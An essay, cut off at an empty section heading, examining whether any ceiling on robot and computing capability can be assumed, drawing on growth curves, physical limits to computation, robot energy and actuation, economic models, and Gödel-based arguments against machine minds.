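# Extrapolating progress in robotics and computing: can any ceiling on capability be assumed?

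## The argument against assuming a ceiling

A robot is a machine that senses its surroundings, computes what to do and acts through moving parts. Its abilities depend on chips and software, and also on motors, joints, sensors and batteries. Computers have improved enormously since the mid-twentieth century, but robots have improved less evenly. According to the Stanford Emerging Technology Review, a survey of new technologies from Stanford University, autonomous robots excel in structured settings, while people keep the advantage where conditions are hard to predict. Anyone planning around robots, whether for a labour market, a nursing home or an army, needs some view of how long people will keep that advantage.

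A common way to arrive at an assumed ceiling is to look at the robots that exist. *How exposed is work to robotics?* (2026), for instance, rates occupations by their exposure to 16 robot capabilities. In the law of war, *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* (2025) quotes critics who hold that autonomous weapons would face "great, if not insurmountable, difficulties" in telling lawful targets from unlawful ones. A study that draws its conclusions from what robots can do at the time of writing can be called a current-technology analysis. The critics' phrase shows how easily such an analysis can turn into a claim about the future. It moves from describing current machines ("great") to covering every machine that anyone will ever build ("insurmountable").

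### The argument in four steps

The objection to this way of reasoning starts from the history of technology:

1. Electricity and silicon electronics kept improving, past limits that people had supposed to be final.
2. Nothing known marks the present as the point where such improvement stops.
3. So nobody may assume a ceiling on what robots and computers can do.
4. So analyses that rest on current robots are unreliable.

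A ceiling here means a level of capability that further development will not pass. Umbrello and Wood (2021) give much of the argument against assuming one in a single sentence of *Autonomous Weapons Systems and the Contextual Nature of Hors de Combat Status*. They write that weapons may face technical obstacles now, but that this does not rule out later success "as technology surpasses those barriers". By writing "as", they take for granted that technology will surpass the barriers, which is a stronger claim than that it might.

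That slip is to confuse two claims. Step 3 supports only the weaker one, that there is no reason to assume a ceiling, which is a claim about the state of the evidence. The stronger claim, that there is reason to assume there is no ceiling, is about the world and needs evidence of its own. Similarly, someone who has never looked into a cellar has no reason to think either that it is flooded or that it is dry.

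The roboticist Hans Moravec defended a claim closer to the bold one. In Scientific American's *Rise of the Robots*, written around 2008, Moravec called the rapidly rising performance of mass-produced computers the best single reason to expect robots with human abilities. The article also describes what would count against this: a human or animal skill that eludes robots even after their computers match the power of a whole brain. Moravec saw no evidence for such a "missing principle". But by the article's own estimate, a typical home computer was then at least 10,000 times too weak to match a human brain, so nobody could yet have run the test at human level, and the lack of evidence counted for little.

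*Plenty of Room Above Us* argues that human ability is not a natural plateau for intelligence, since it reflects accidents of evolution such as slow neurons and the width of the birth canal. That seems right, but it rules out only one popular candidate for a ceiling. Mind Matters (2025), a news site that an advocacy centre publishes, carried a remark that overreaches in the opposite direction, claiming that everything in the universe eventually reaches a ceiling. Even if that is true, it doesn't specify how high the ceiling is, so a planner can't use it.

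Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy (2023), in *AI Risk Skepticism*, a survey of reasons people give for not worrying about AI, point out that a generation ago many people would have called today's AI impossible. They also warn against using the past to justify scepticism about AI's future. The same caution should apply whether the past is used to predict a slowdown or endless progress.

### What kind of limit?

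Here, "capability" means a task performed at a given level and with a given reliability. Fortune's *Backflips are easy, stairs are hard* (2025) reported that speakers at a technology conference warned that robots that do backflips can have trouble with stairs or a glass of water. "Agility" is therefore too vague to have a ceiling. Reliability matters just as much. Moravec recounts that customers routinely rejected mobile robots that worked flawlessly for a month and then got stuck in corners or fell down stairs. The commercial standard was six months without trouble, while the best robots that mapped their own routes managed days.

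Limits on capability come in at least four kinds, and they differ in how much a new invention can do about them.

A logical or mathematical limit follows from a proof and applies to every machine, whatever its parts. The mathematician Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can determine, for every program and input, whether that program will ever stop running. *Logical Limitations to Machine Ethics with Consequences to Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2014) applies similar reasoning to armed robots.

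A physical limit follows from a law of nature. No signal travels faster than light, which takes about 2.6 seconds to go to the Moon and back, so an operator on Earth cannot see a robot stumble on the Moon and steady it any sooner than that, however good the electronics. An onboard computer can react sooner, so even a hard limit may not rule out the task itself. Ceilings that come from physics, mathematics or logic are principled, unlike guesses based on what machines have failed to do so far.

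A limit specific to one technology may not apply to a machine built another way. The sociologist Margaret Archer gives an example from software. In current computers, each application works in its own memory space, so programs have no general way to share their specialised knowledge. Archer attributes this to the programs' designers and denies that it is intrinsic to AI robots.

An economic limit is a cost above which a machine is possible but not worth having. *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (2023) estimates that for artificial general intelligence, AI that could do more or less any human work, to transform the economy, a robot body and the computation behind it must together cost less than $25 an hour. If $10 of that goes to the body, and the body lasts 20,000 hours, it can cost about $200,000. Limits like this change with prices. The paper also mentions Tesla's statement that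 its Optimus robot could sell for as little as $20,000, a tenth of that amount.

The roboticist Rodney Brooks raises a worry that fits none of the four. He thinks human-level AI is possible in principle, but suspects that people may not be smart enough to work out how to build it. Such a limit on the builders may be temporary, because *Taking AI Welfare Seriously* (2024) notes that AI systems have begun to contribute to AI research.

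### Exponential growth, S-curves and envelopes

The historical half of the argument is about the shapes of growth curves. A quantity grows exponentially when it multiplies by the same factor in each equal period of time. A famous example is Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years.

Moravec used such growth to forecast when computers would match the human brain. He estimated that matching the image-processing circuitry of the human retina takes about 1,000 million instructions per second. The whole brain weighs roughly 75,000 times as much as that circuitry, so matching it would take, in round numbers, 100 trillion instructions per second. A home computer in 2008 could perform about 10 billion. The gap is a factor of 10,000, or a little over 13 doublings, which would take about 13 years if computing power doubled every year and 27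 if it doubled every two years. Moravec expected 20 or 30 years. Scaling up by weight is crude, but a tenfold error in the estimate for the brain would shift the date by only three or four doublings. Exponential extrapolation is so attractive because large errors change the date so little, provided that the doubling continues.

A ceiling on capability cannot necessarily be assumed. An S-curve is growth that starts out nearly exponential, slows, and levels off at a ceiling. An envelope is the overall trend across successive technologies, each of which may follow its own S-curve. In the invented example below, steady growth means doubling every year. Technology A starts at the same pace but has a ceiling of 1,000. Technology B appears in year 5, starts from 1, and has a ceiling of a million.

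| Year | Steady doubling | Technology A | Technology B | Best available (the envelope) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | – | 1 |
| 5 | 32 | 31 | 1 | 31 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 506 | 32 | 506 |
| 12 | 4,096 | 804 | 128 | 804 |
| 15 | 32,768 | 970 | 1,023 | 1,023 |
| 20 | 1,048,576 | 999 | 31,728 | 31,728 |

In year 5 technology A is only 3% behind the exponential, a difference that ordinary measurement error could easily hide. Five years of rapid growth are therefore no evidence against a ceiling that is still some distance away. By year 12 technology A has plainly flattened and technology B still looks like a toy, but anyone who declared the ceiling reached would be wrong within a few years. The envelope is not a smooth exponential. Between years 12 and 15 the best available machine improves by about a quarter, whereas steady doubling would have made it eight times as good.

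Factory vehicles are a small example of a limit that came from one technique and disappeared when the technique changed. Moravec describes vehicles that could travel only on permanently fixed routes because they followed wires buried under the concrete, a technique from the 1960s. Later vehicles used magnets or bar codes as landmarks, and by 2007 Moravec's own company was selling ones that learned a route from a single guided walk and found their way with cameras.

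A teaching text on information technology from Open Textbooks for Hong Kong notes that when one technology's exponential growth ends, inventors have more reason to look for a replacement, but they may reach the limits of the old technology without finding one. The text adds that many consider this unlikely. That view is fair, but a stronger incentive to search does not guarantee that inventors will find a replacement.

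### The missing premise about speed

Even if nobody can name a ceiling, a study of what robots will do to warehouse jobs by 2030 could still be sound, because a machine that arrives in 2060 would not affect its findings. To show that the study is unreliable, the argument needs the further premise that robots will gain the abilities the study assumes they lack, and will do so within the period it covers. That premise is about how fast robots will improve, which steps 1 to 3 do not address.

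The premise may well be true in a given case, but that depends heavily on the rate of progress. Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* puts the doubling time at about two years for computation per dollar in AI chips, a year or less for the efficiency of AI algorithms, and perhaps one to four years for the efficiency of robot technology. If a job needs robots a hundred times as efficient as today's, that is between six and seven doublings, which take about 7 years at the fast end of the range for robots and about 27 at the slow end. A study of the next ten years that assumes robots can't do the job would therefore be wrong at the fast rate but not at the slow one. This calculation also assumes that efficiency turns into capability at a known rate, which may not be true. Nobody can tell from a price curve when a robot will be able to carry a full glass upstairs a thousand times without a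 spill.

Foresight Institute's *Moore's Law and Robotics* openly states another assumption needed to extrapolate from electronics to robots, which is that robots will improve rapidly along with chips if computation is the bottleneck. It adds that engineers in 1900 already had the skill to build steam-powered robots with human size and range of motion, and Moravec likewise thought existing arms and mechanisms were adequate for manual work. *Expressivity in Natural and Artificial Systems* (2018) is less optimistic about robot bodies. Over about 15 years, the transistor counts of robots' onboard processors climbed into the billions, while the number of physical configurations available to the robots stayed at about the same order of magnitude. By that measure NAO, a small humanoid, is comparable to a 1960s chip with 256 transistors. The number of configurations is a poor guide to strength or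 touch, so I would not rely on the figure, but it is a reason for caution about predicting a robot's future from its processor.

Some of the best-known sceptics about robots don't rely on a ceiling on capability. In Robohub's *Why robots will not be smarter than humans by 2029*, the roboticist Alan Winfield argued that robots smarter than humans would require new theories of intelligence and development, and that 15 years was too short a time to find them. According to Deccan Herald's *Robotics pioneer says the field has lost its way*, Brooks expects that over 15 years much of the money now going into humanoid robots will disappear and today's models will be long gone. Either forecast may be wrong, but anyone who wants to refute it has to show that progress will be faster than its author expects, not just that capability has no ceiling.

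Umbrello and Wood reject the inference that today's obstacles are permanent. They can consistently rely on those obstacles in their advice for the present, which is that human commanders should keep the final say over the rules of engagement. Umbrello, Torres and De Bellis (2019), in *The Future of War*, are bolder and, based on the trend, expect robotic weapons to learn to tell combatants from civilians reliably. But they also state their moral conclusion conditionally: if such machines arrive, only the machines should fight.

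### The Asilomar principle and the burden of proof

In 2017 the Future of Life Institute, a think tank concerned with large-scale risks from technology, published the 23 Asilomar principles for AI as *AI Principles*. Principle 19, "Capability Caution", states the modest claim that, since there is no consensus, "we should avoid strong assumptions regarding upper limits on future AI capabilities". The California Legislature's resolution *California ACR 96 Asilomar AI Principles* (2023) contains the same wording.

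The principle's promoters were less careful than the principle itself. Conn (2017), in *How Smart Can AI Get?*, an article for the institute, explained it as meaning that until there is concrete evidence, "it's safer to assume that there are no upper limits". This restates the bold claim as a rule of prudence. The researchers Conn interviewed agreed with the principle for different reasons. Roman Yampolskiy compared it to cryptography, where designers prepare for the worst case, and added that if the assumption proves wrong "we will still be in great shape". Dan Weld disliked strong assumptions of any kind, but was bothered by the premise about speed, because the principle seemed to imply superhuman AI "very soon".

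Yampolskiy's reassurance holds only where overestimating the machine is harmless. Anders Sandberg's *The capability caution principle and the principle of maximal awkwardness* offers a better rule, which is to design for the most awkward possibility and put the burden of proof on whichever belief would be dangerous if mistaken. For someone guarding against misuse of AI, the awkward possibility is that it works extremely well, and soon. But Sandberg says the principle "goes both ways", so nobody should assume very high limits either, or count on a highly capable machine to solve a problem such as monitoring another machine.

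On the evidence alone, it is fairly clear that anyone who asserts a ceiling has to say at what level it lies and what kind of limit sets it. Denying that there is a ceiling also requires an argument, and a list of past ceilings that turned out to be false is only the start of one. In *Is It Possible That Robots Will Not One Day Become Persons?*, Reiss (2023) openly shifts the burden of proof by asking what would have to be true for robots never to become persons, and reaches the suitably limited conclusion that nobody can absolutely rule out that they will. Those who dismiss a study because robots will improve have to say which improvement would overturn its findings, and by when.

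Who should bear the burden of proof also depends on the decision being made. A treaty on autonomous weapons is a bad one if it works only while the weapons stay clumsy, so anyone who doubts that they will improve should have to prove it. The burden is reversed in elderly care, where a ministry that trains fewer nurses because it expects robots needs evidence that they will come in time. *Can 'Robots Won't Save Japan' Save Robotics?* (2024), a review of an ethnography of care robots, describes defenders of such robots who concede that essential services are out of reach for now but suggest that these will become feasible as the technology improves. The review warns that when such hopes rest on unsubstantiated hypotheticals, the result is too often an ineffective product.

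## What physics allows computers and robot bodies to do

For some quantities, we can calculate a limit from physics that applies even to machines nobody has built. The headroom, which is the ratio of a known limit to the best performance achieved today, matters most to planners. A limit ten times above today's best performance is worth planning around, but one 10²⁰ times above it is too distant to matter in practice.

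### The energy cost of erasing a bit

In 1961 the physicist Rolf Landauer showed that erasing one bit of information gives off at least kT ln 2 of heat, where k is Boltzmann's constant (1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin), T is the temperature in kelvin and ln 2 is about 0.69. At 300 kelvin, the temperature of a warm room, this is 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules. Experimenters confirmed the principle in 2012, according to Markov's review *Limits on Fundamental Limits to Computation* (2014).

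The bound follows from the microscopic laws of motion, which are one-to-one, so two different starting states never turn into the same final state. Erasing a bit leaves a 0 whether the bit held a 0 or a 1. The difference between those two cases must therefore persist outside the bit, and if it goes into the random motion of molecules, it is heat. So the bound applies to losing information rather than to computing itself.

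*Ultimate physical limits to computation* (Lloyd, 2000) shows how a machine can compute without losing information. An ordinary AND gate takes two bits and returns 1 only if both are 1. An output of 0 could have come from three different inputs, so the gate loses information. A Toffoli gate takes three bits, passes the first two through unchanged, and flips the third only if the first two are both 1. If the third bit starts at 0, it ends up as the AND of the other two. The gate preserves its inputs, and applying it again undoes the step. Charles Bennett showed in 1973 that reversible steps like this are enough for any computation. Landauer's bound therefore limits only machines that discard information, as today's commercial chips do.

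Reversible machines have to store information they would otherwise discard, and correcting an error still means erasing information, which dissipates kT ln 2 of energy per bit. Markov also doubts that they are practical. Some superconducting circuits at 4 kelvin do run below Landauer's bound, but they apparently fail to scale up. Conventional chips lose 30 to 60% of their energy in wires and in the repeaters that boost signals along them, where reversible logic saves nothing. These engineering objections, from 2014, make this way around Landauer's bound look difficult but don't rule it out.

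### Speed, memory and distance

Under quantum mechanics, a system with average energy E needs at least πħ/2E seconds to change into a clearly distinguishable state, where ħ is the reduced Planck constant, 1.05 × 10⁻³⁴ joule seconds. A logical operation is a change of this kind, so a computer with energy E can perform at most 2E/πħ operations a second. Lloyd applies this to one kilogram of matter, which by E = mc² contains 9 × 10¹⁶ joules, and gets a maximum of 5.4 × 10⁵⁰ operations a second. Dividing the energy among more processors doesn't raise the total, because each one then runs proportionally slower.

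The calculation assumes that the computer can use its entire mass as energy for computation. Lloyd estimates that a one-litre machine of this kind could store about 10³¹ bits, but it would be a plasma at more than half a billion degrees. Even with only one error in ten billion operations, removing the errors would take 4 × 10²⁶ watts, about the output of the Sun. Lloyd also gives a less extreme figure for ordinary matter. A kilogram contains roughly 10²⁵ atomic nuclei, and if each held one bit and handled 10¹⁵ operations a second, the total would be 10⁴⁰ operations a second. Getting data in and out would still be a serious problem, because reading 10²³ bits one after another at a trillion bits a second takes thousands of years.

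The most distant limit comes from cosmology. Krauss and Starkman, in *Universal Limits on Computation*, assume that the expansion of the universe keeps accelerating under a cosmological constant, which puts most matter permanently out of reach. They estimate that a civilisation could ever gather at most 3.5 × 10⁶⁷ joules in one place. Dividing this by the Landauer limit, the minimum energy needed per bit, at the lowest temperature such a universe allows, they get 1.35 × 10¹²⁰ bits for all of the future. Reaching that total from a single bit would take about 400 doublings, or 600 years at 18 months each, which is also the longest that Krauss and Starkman think Moore's law could run.

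The speed of light already restricts how engineers lay out a processor. Nvidia's H100, the leading AI chip of 2023, runs at 1.83 billion clock cycles a second, and light travels only 16 centimetres in one cycle. Signals in real wires are slower, and Markov notes that one cycle is already far too short for a signal to cross a whole chip. Light would cross a two-metre robot body in about 7 nanoseconds, and in a thousandth of a second it could travel to a data centre 150 kilometres away and back. Delays this short hardly restrict how quickly a robot can catch itself when it trips.

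### How much room one chip has left

CMOS, the standard way of building digital chips, uses paired transistors that switch by moving electric charge. In *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors*, Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) estimate the maximum number of arithmetic operations such a chip could perform per joule. They start from Landauer's bound and raise it by a factor of 10 to 100, because a transistor operating at the bound could not store a bit reliably. (They give kT ln 2 as 4 × 10⁻²¹ joules, which is actually the value of kT, but the error is tiny compared with their other uncertainties.) They then allow for 30 to 3,000 transistor switches per operation on 4-bit numbers, and add the energy needed to charge the wires, which depends on wire length and the square of the voltage.

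"Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors" gives a central estimate of 4.7 × 10¹⁵ four-bit operations per joule for the maximum efficiency of CMOS processors. The energy needed per operation grows roughly with the square of the number of bits, so the limit for 16-bit numbers is 16 times lower, about 2.9 × 10¹⁴. Nvidia's H100 chip performs about 10¹⁵ sixteen-bit operations a second on 700 watts, or 1.4 × 10¹² per joule. The estimated limit is about 207 times higher.

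Comparing the H100 directly with Landauer's bound requires an assumption about how many bits each operation erases. The lowest figure that Ho and colleagues allow is 30 switches per four-bit operation, which scales to 480 for sixteen bits. If each switch erases one bit, the minimum energy is 1.4 × 10⁻¹⁸ joules per operation. The H100 uses 7 × 10⁻¹³ joules, about 500,000 times as much. A more efficient circuit might erase far fewer bits, but an irreversible operation that turns two 16-bit numbers into one must erase at least 16. The last column below assumes that efficiency keeps doubling every 2.7 years, the recent rate for graphics chips according to Ho and colleagues.

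| Limit | Headroom above the H100 | Doublings | Years |
|---|---|---|---|
| CMOS, central estimate | 207 | 7.7 | 21 |
| Landauer, 480 bits erased per operation | 500,000 | 19 | 51 |
| Landauer, 16 bits erased per operation | 15 million | 24 | 64 |
| Fully reversible computing | no limit from Landauer | – | – |

The CMOS estimate is uncertain by about a factor of five in either direction, so the limit could be reached anywhere from 14 to 27 years after 2023, with a central estimate of 21. If the trend has held, about one of the 7.7 doublings has already occurred in chips on sale at the end of 2026.

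The CMOS limit should worry planners most, because it falls within the working life of people now starting their careers. But it applies to only one technology. Ho and colleagues leave out reversible logic, optical connections, analogue computing, carbon nanotubes and designs that merge memory with logic. They estimate roughly where the S-curve of conventional silicon flattens out, but not whether a successor will keep the overall curve rising.

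At 2023 prices, an H100 GPU cost about $30,000 and used about $3,000 of electricity over five years. Cheaper manufacturing can lower the hardware price almost indefinitely, but the electricity cost can fall only if chips become more efficient or power becomes cheaper. If hardware prices keep dropping, the energy limit will eventually set the price of computation.

### Loose limits and tight ones

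Markov arranges the known limits in a grid, with rows that run from laws of nature down to software. A selection gives the idea:

| Level | Limits on making and running chips | Limits of energy, time and space |
|---|---|---|
| Fundamental | Diffraction of light | Landauer's bound, speed of light |
| Material | How easily charge moves | Heat flow, atomic spacing |
| Device | Leakage, ageing | Signal-to-noise ratio |
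| Circuit | Delay, manufacturing yield | Cooling, power density |
| System and software | Specification, cost | Synchronisation, parallelism |

Markov concludes that engineers can often get around the limits of a particular technology, that energy limits derived from first principles are very loose, and that "reasonably tight limits are rare". The best example of a limit that engineers got around is in the first row. Chipmakers print circuits with light, and diffraction prevents a lens from focusing light to a spot much smaller than its wavelength. With 193-nanometre lasers and the best optics, the smallest spot is about 69 nanometres across. Yet manufacturers used those same lasers for chip generations from 45 down to 14 nanometres. One of their methods was to distort the stencil so that the blurred image came out in the right shape. They worked within the law of diffraction, but showed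 that it was wrong to assume a printed feature can be no smaller than a focused spot. Assumptions like that are the first thing to look for when someone derives a ceiling from a law of physics.

A much tighter bound, published in 1988 by the computer scientist David Fisher, limits how far parallel processors can speed up a calculation. In t steps, signals can reach only processors within a distance proportional to t. A flat chip has about t² processors within that distance, and each performs at most t operations, so the total is at most about t³. A job of a trillion operations therefore takes at least about 10,000 steps, however many processors work on it. Stacking chips in three dimensions raises the total to about t⁴ and lowers the minimum to about 1,000 steps. No new material gets around this argument, because it depends only on signals having a finite speed and processors having a finite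 size.

The loosest physical limits are so distant that estimates of when computing would reach them differ. Markov estimates from Lloyd's limit that Moore's law could last another 150 years. In the Google DeepMind paper *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) use the same limit to argue that it cannot last past 2250. They conclude that such limits should have no meaningful effect on when AI reaches the level of highly skilled people. That is reasonable for Lloyd's limit, but the conventional chips that AI runs on may have only about two decades of progress left.

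### Energy for a robot's body

A robot also has to carry its energy, and animals are far better at this. *Ethorobotic rats for rodent behavioral research*, a study of how to build robotic rats, estimates that a rat running at full speed uses about 3 kilocalories in half an hour, or 7 watts. A 50-gram lithium battery could supply that for an hour (140 watt-hours per kilogram), so the robot needs 25 grams of battery for the half hour. The rat can run that long on a third of a gram of fat, which holds about 9 kilocalories per gram.

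That is a factor of 75, which agrees well with the estimate in *Why can animals outrun robots?* (Burden, 2024). Burden, a roboticist who co-wrote a large review comparing animals with running machines, estimates that metabolism would give a robot about ten times the range of petrol and nearly a hundred times that of batteries. Part of the gap between batteries and fuel is physical, because fat and petrol react with oxygen from the air, while an ordinary battery has to carry everything that takes part in its reaction. But no physical law limits robots to batteries or prevents them from recharging. As Burden points out, metabolism's range advantage disappears once there are petrol stations or electrical outlets along the way.

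A robot's energy use depends even more on its design. A standard measure for walking divides the mechanical work of the motors or muscles by the walker's weight times the distance covered. *The implications of embodiment for behavior and cognition* (2012) quotes values of about 0.05 for people, 0.055 for a two-legged robot from Cornell and 1.6 for Honda's humanoid Asimo. For a body of 50 kilograms, that is roughly 27 joules per metre at Cornell's rate and 785 at Asimo's. The Cornell robot did little except walk on level ground, so it is no replacement for a general-purpose humanoid. But it shows that Asimo's high energy use came from the way it worked, with stiff joints and powerful motors that enforced a planned path, and not from physics. In principle, moving a weight along level ground at constant speed takes no work, though lifting it takes a minimum amount that no design can reduce.

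Computing draws on the same battery. *Explosive Growth from AI Automation* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) uses a best guess of 10¹⁵ operations a second for the human brain, ten times Moravec's figure. One H100 performs about that many. At 700 watts, it would drain 5 kilograms of battery an hour, a heavy burden for a walking robot. At the CMOS limit, the same work would take about 3.4 watts, or 24 grams of battery an hour. Even if the brain estimate is ten times too low, the power would be 34 watts. Matching the brain's operations per second would not guarantee matching its skill, but the energy limits of ordinary silicon do not prevent a robot from carrying as much computing power as a person.

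### Motors, muscles and bones

Muscle delivers around 200 watts per kilogram. Good hobby servo motors deliver about 700, and high-performance brushless ones deliver more, according to the study of robotic rats. Engineered materials match or exceed bone in strength for their weight, though only composites combine that strength with bone's flexibility. Burden's review compared the power supply, frame, actuators, sensors and control of animals and machines. It found that engineered parts do at least as well as biological ones "with few exceptions", according to its abstract, reprinted in Robophilosophy's *Why Animals Can (Still) Outrun Robots*. Animals still run better, which the review attributes to the way their parts work together.

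This argument by elimination depends on having compared the right properties of the parts. Burden admits that the usual measures of components evidently fail to predict how well the whole machine runs, and that nobody has a satisfactory measure of agility or robustness. Still, the example of a parasitic wasp makes it hard to blame a lack of computing power. The wasp destroys more than 7,000 of its roughly 7,400 neurons as a pupa, and the adult uses the fewer than 400 that remain to fly, find hosts and infect them.

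Tao, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking speed scaling in quadrupedal robots via Huygens' coupled-pendulum dynamics*, note that modern robot motors exceed muscle in both power density and peak torque, the greatest twisting force they can exert, yet four-legged robots had remained well short of animal speeds. Engineers usually make robot legs as light as possible, but Tao and colleagues asked whether heavy legs could help by passing energy between them, as two pendulum clocks do through a shared beam. In their model of a robot running at 10 metres a second, reversing the thigh's swing takes about 250 newton-metres of torque, 2.5 times what the hip motor can deliver. The motion of the other limbs, transmitted through the trunk, supplies much of the difference as the thigh reverses.

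They designed a 36-kilogram robot, BP2, around this effect. It reached 10.74 metres a second outdoors and ran 100 metres in 12.2 seconds, and its top speed was 22% above the previous record. A formula that Tao and colleagues quote for mammals predicts about 16.6 metres a second for an animal of that weight, so BP2 reached roughly 65% of the predicted speed. An estimate that treated the motor's torque as the limit on speed would have been too low.

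Physics sets some limits on robot bodies. If a robot doubles in every dimension, its weight rises eightfold but the cross-section of its legs rises only fourfold, so large machines need stronger materials or proportionally thicker legs. A motor's torque grows in proportion to its current, but the heat in its windings grows with the square of the current, so it can sustain its peak torque only briefly. Better cooling and gearing raise this limit, and legs that need less torque, like BP2's, may avoid the problem for a given task.

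Animals and vehicles also seem to face similar trade-offs. *From cockroaches to tanks* finds that one relation between power, mass and speed describes both. The paper recommends using such relations to set design targets for military robots, because these robots take years to develop and stay in use for decades, which makes current experience a poor guide. But the relation summarises existing machines and animals, and future ones need not follow it.

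### Ceilings in an economic model

Forecasters can build limits like these into their equations instead of arguing about whether there are any. *GATE* (2025), a model of AI and economic growth from the research group Epoch AI, does this for both hardware and software. Let H be the amount of computation that a dollar of hardware buys, H₀ its value at the start and Hmax its ceiling. The model takes the growth rate that research spending would otherwise produce and multiplies it by

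(log Hmax − log H) / (log Hmax − log H₀).

This factor is 1 at the start and falls to 0 at the ceiling. The table illustrates its effect using the 207-fold headroom and 2.7-year doubling time from above, assuming a constant underlying growth rate. It compares GATE's formula with growth that continues at full speed and then stops abruptly at the ceiling.

| Years from start | Full speed until the ceiling | GATE's gradual slowdown |
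|---|---|---|
| 10 | 13 times better | 8 times better |
| 20 | 170 | 27 |
| 50 | 207 | 128 |

So a ceiling can matter long before anyone reaches it. After 20 years the two paths differ sixfold, although they share the same limit and initial speed. However, the shape of the slowdown is an assumption, and a slightly odd one. The factor equals 1 at whatever date the simulation begins, so in effect the ceiling starts slowing progress today. If the simulation had started in 1990 with the same ceiling and underlying growth, it would have shown progress slowing ever since.

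GATE also caps total usable computation at 2 × 10³⁸ operations a year, because the Earth can shed only so much heat. Epoch AI gets this figure by multiplying a limit on the energy efficiency of CMOS chips, based on Ho and colleagues, by 1% of the solar energy that the Earth receives. The cap equals roughly 800,000 H100s for every person alive. Erdil and Besiroglu also find plenty of room for growth in other physical resources, since the Earth receives about a thousand times more energy from sunlight than people use. They accept that some resource must eventually stop growth, and ask whether it would do so soon enough to matter.

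Despite these ceilings, the share of work tasks that AI can do in GATE may still reach 100%. This happens once the computation behind the largest AI system, adjusted for better software, passes a threshold that the user chooses. The physical limits prevent full automation only if that threshold lies above them, and the threshold isn't derived from physics. The model also doesn't distinguish manual from mental tasks, so it can't be used to judge whether robot bodies would limit automation.

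### From physical quantities to tasks

A limit on energy or operations rules out a task only if the task requires more than the limit allows. For example, a 50-kilogram robot that draws 500 watts can't work for a week on one charge, because at 140 watt-hours per kilogram, the battery would weigh 600 kilograms.

Most tasks that people care about have modest physical requirements and are difficult for other reasons. Carrying a glass of water up three metres of stairs takes a 50-kilogram robot about 1,500 joules of work against gravity. A battery of about 3 kilograms could power a thousand trips if no energy were wasted, and no law of physics prevents the robot from completing them all without a spill.

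Human beings are also proof of what physics permits. Erdil and Besiroglu argue that, since the brain exists, human-level thinking cannot in principle require more energy or data than a person uses. The same reasoning applies to manual work. If a nurse can lift a patient safely, physics allows something of about a nurse's size and power to do it. Shah and colleagues also looked for a principled argument that AI will stop improving when it matches the best people, and found none. They point to chess, where the best program is rated 3,643 and the strongest human player ever was rated 2,882. Their paper is about non-physical tasks, but the laws of physics don't limit robot bodies to human ability either. Those laws don't show how to build such a machine or how long it will take.

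## Arguments that some abilities are impossible for machines

Physics allows machines as capable as people, but some philosophers and scientists have argued on other grounds that computers can never match the human mind. If one of them were right, there would be a ceiling in principle, and we would have much less need to study trends. Their arguments start from mathematical logic, bodily skill, the behaviour of complex systems and the time computations take.

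### Gödel's theorem

The logician Kurt Gödel proved that any consistent formal system capable of simple arithmetic cannot prove some true statements. A formal system is a fixed set of axioms and rules of inference, and it is consistent if it never yields a contradiction. Gödel constructed a sentence that amounts to "this sentence is not provable in the system". If the system proved the sentence, the sentence would be false. So a consistent system cannot prove it, and the sentence is therefore true.

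The philosopher J.R. Lucas (1961), in *Minds, Machines and Goedel*, used this to argue that minds are not machines:

1. Any machine that follows definite rules corresponds to a formal system.
2. If that system is consistent and includes arithmetic, it has a Gödel sentence, which the machine cannot produce as true.
3. A person can see that the sentence is true.
4. So no machine can do everything that a human mind can do.

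Turing had objected that a person who recognizes the truth of a Gödel sentence one machine can't prove hasn't outdone all machines at once, since another machine might prove it. Lucas answered that one failure per machine is enough for his argument. Engineers can add the sentence as an axiom, or even add a rule that keeps generating such sentences, but the result is a different machine with its own Gödel sentence.

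The third premise is the weak one. A person can see that the sentence is true *if* the system is consistent, but a machine can prove that too. To conclude that the sentence is true, the person must also know that the system is consistent, and Lucas admits that there is no absolute proof of this. Chalmers (1995), in *Minds, Machines, and Mathematics*, considers what would follow if human reasoning were itself a sound formal system (one that proves only truths), perhaps as complex as the brain. By Gödel's theorem, people would then be unable to establish that this system is consistent. That would hardly be surprising, and it is no evidence against artificial intelligence.

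The physicist Roger Penrose devised an argument that avoids this reply. In Penrose (1996), a mathematician supposes that a formal system F captures every method of proof open to people. Let F′ be F with the added assumption "I am F". The mathematician trusts those methods of proof, so on this supposition F′ is sound and its Gödel sentence is true. F′ cannot prove that sentence, yet the mathematician can see that it is true, which contradicts the supposition.

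Chalmers argues that the contradiction comes from the mathematician's certainty of being sound, and would arise whether or not the mind is a computer. For any reasoner, let G be the sentence "this reasoner does not believe G". Believing G would lead the reasoner into a contradiction. A reasoner who can follow this argument will accept "if I am consistent, I do not believe G", and "I do not believe G" is G itself. A reasoner who is also certain of being consistent will therefore conclude that G is true, and so believe it and become inconsistent.

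Penrose replied that the paradox disappears if the reasoner judges only statements of the form "this computation never halts". His example of a reasoner that can safely trust itself is an oracle that judges every such statement correctly, which no computer can do. But the restriction doesn't help a reasoner that is a computer program, because "this program will never output G" is itself a statement that a computation never halts. So programs cannot be certain of their own soundness, and Penrose has to show that people can. He specifies that he means an idealised mathematician, but real mathematicians make mistakes, so we can infer little from his conclusion about whether machines could match them.

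*Provability of Consistency* (2026) goes further and rejects the premise that formal systems cannot prove their own consistency. It argues that Peano arithmetic, the standard axioms for whole numbers, can verify the consistency of its own actual derivations, and that Gödel's formula for consistency demands more than consistency requires. If the paper is right, Lucas and Penrose lose that premise, but Chalmers's replies work either way.

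In his paper, Lucas concedes that people may one day build a machine to simulate any particular piece of mind-like behaviour, and denies only that one machine could simulate every piece. He calls the question the machine cannot answer "rather niggling, even trivial". Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Lucas-Penrose Argument about Gödel's Theorem* quotes a 1990 restatement in which Lucas disclaims any proof that minds are inherently better than machines. Since nursing, driving and laundry are particular tasks, Lucas's argument would put no ceiling on machines' ability to do them, even if it succeeded.

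### Skill that nobody can write down

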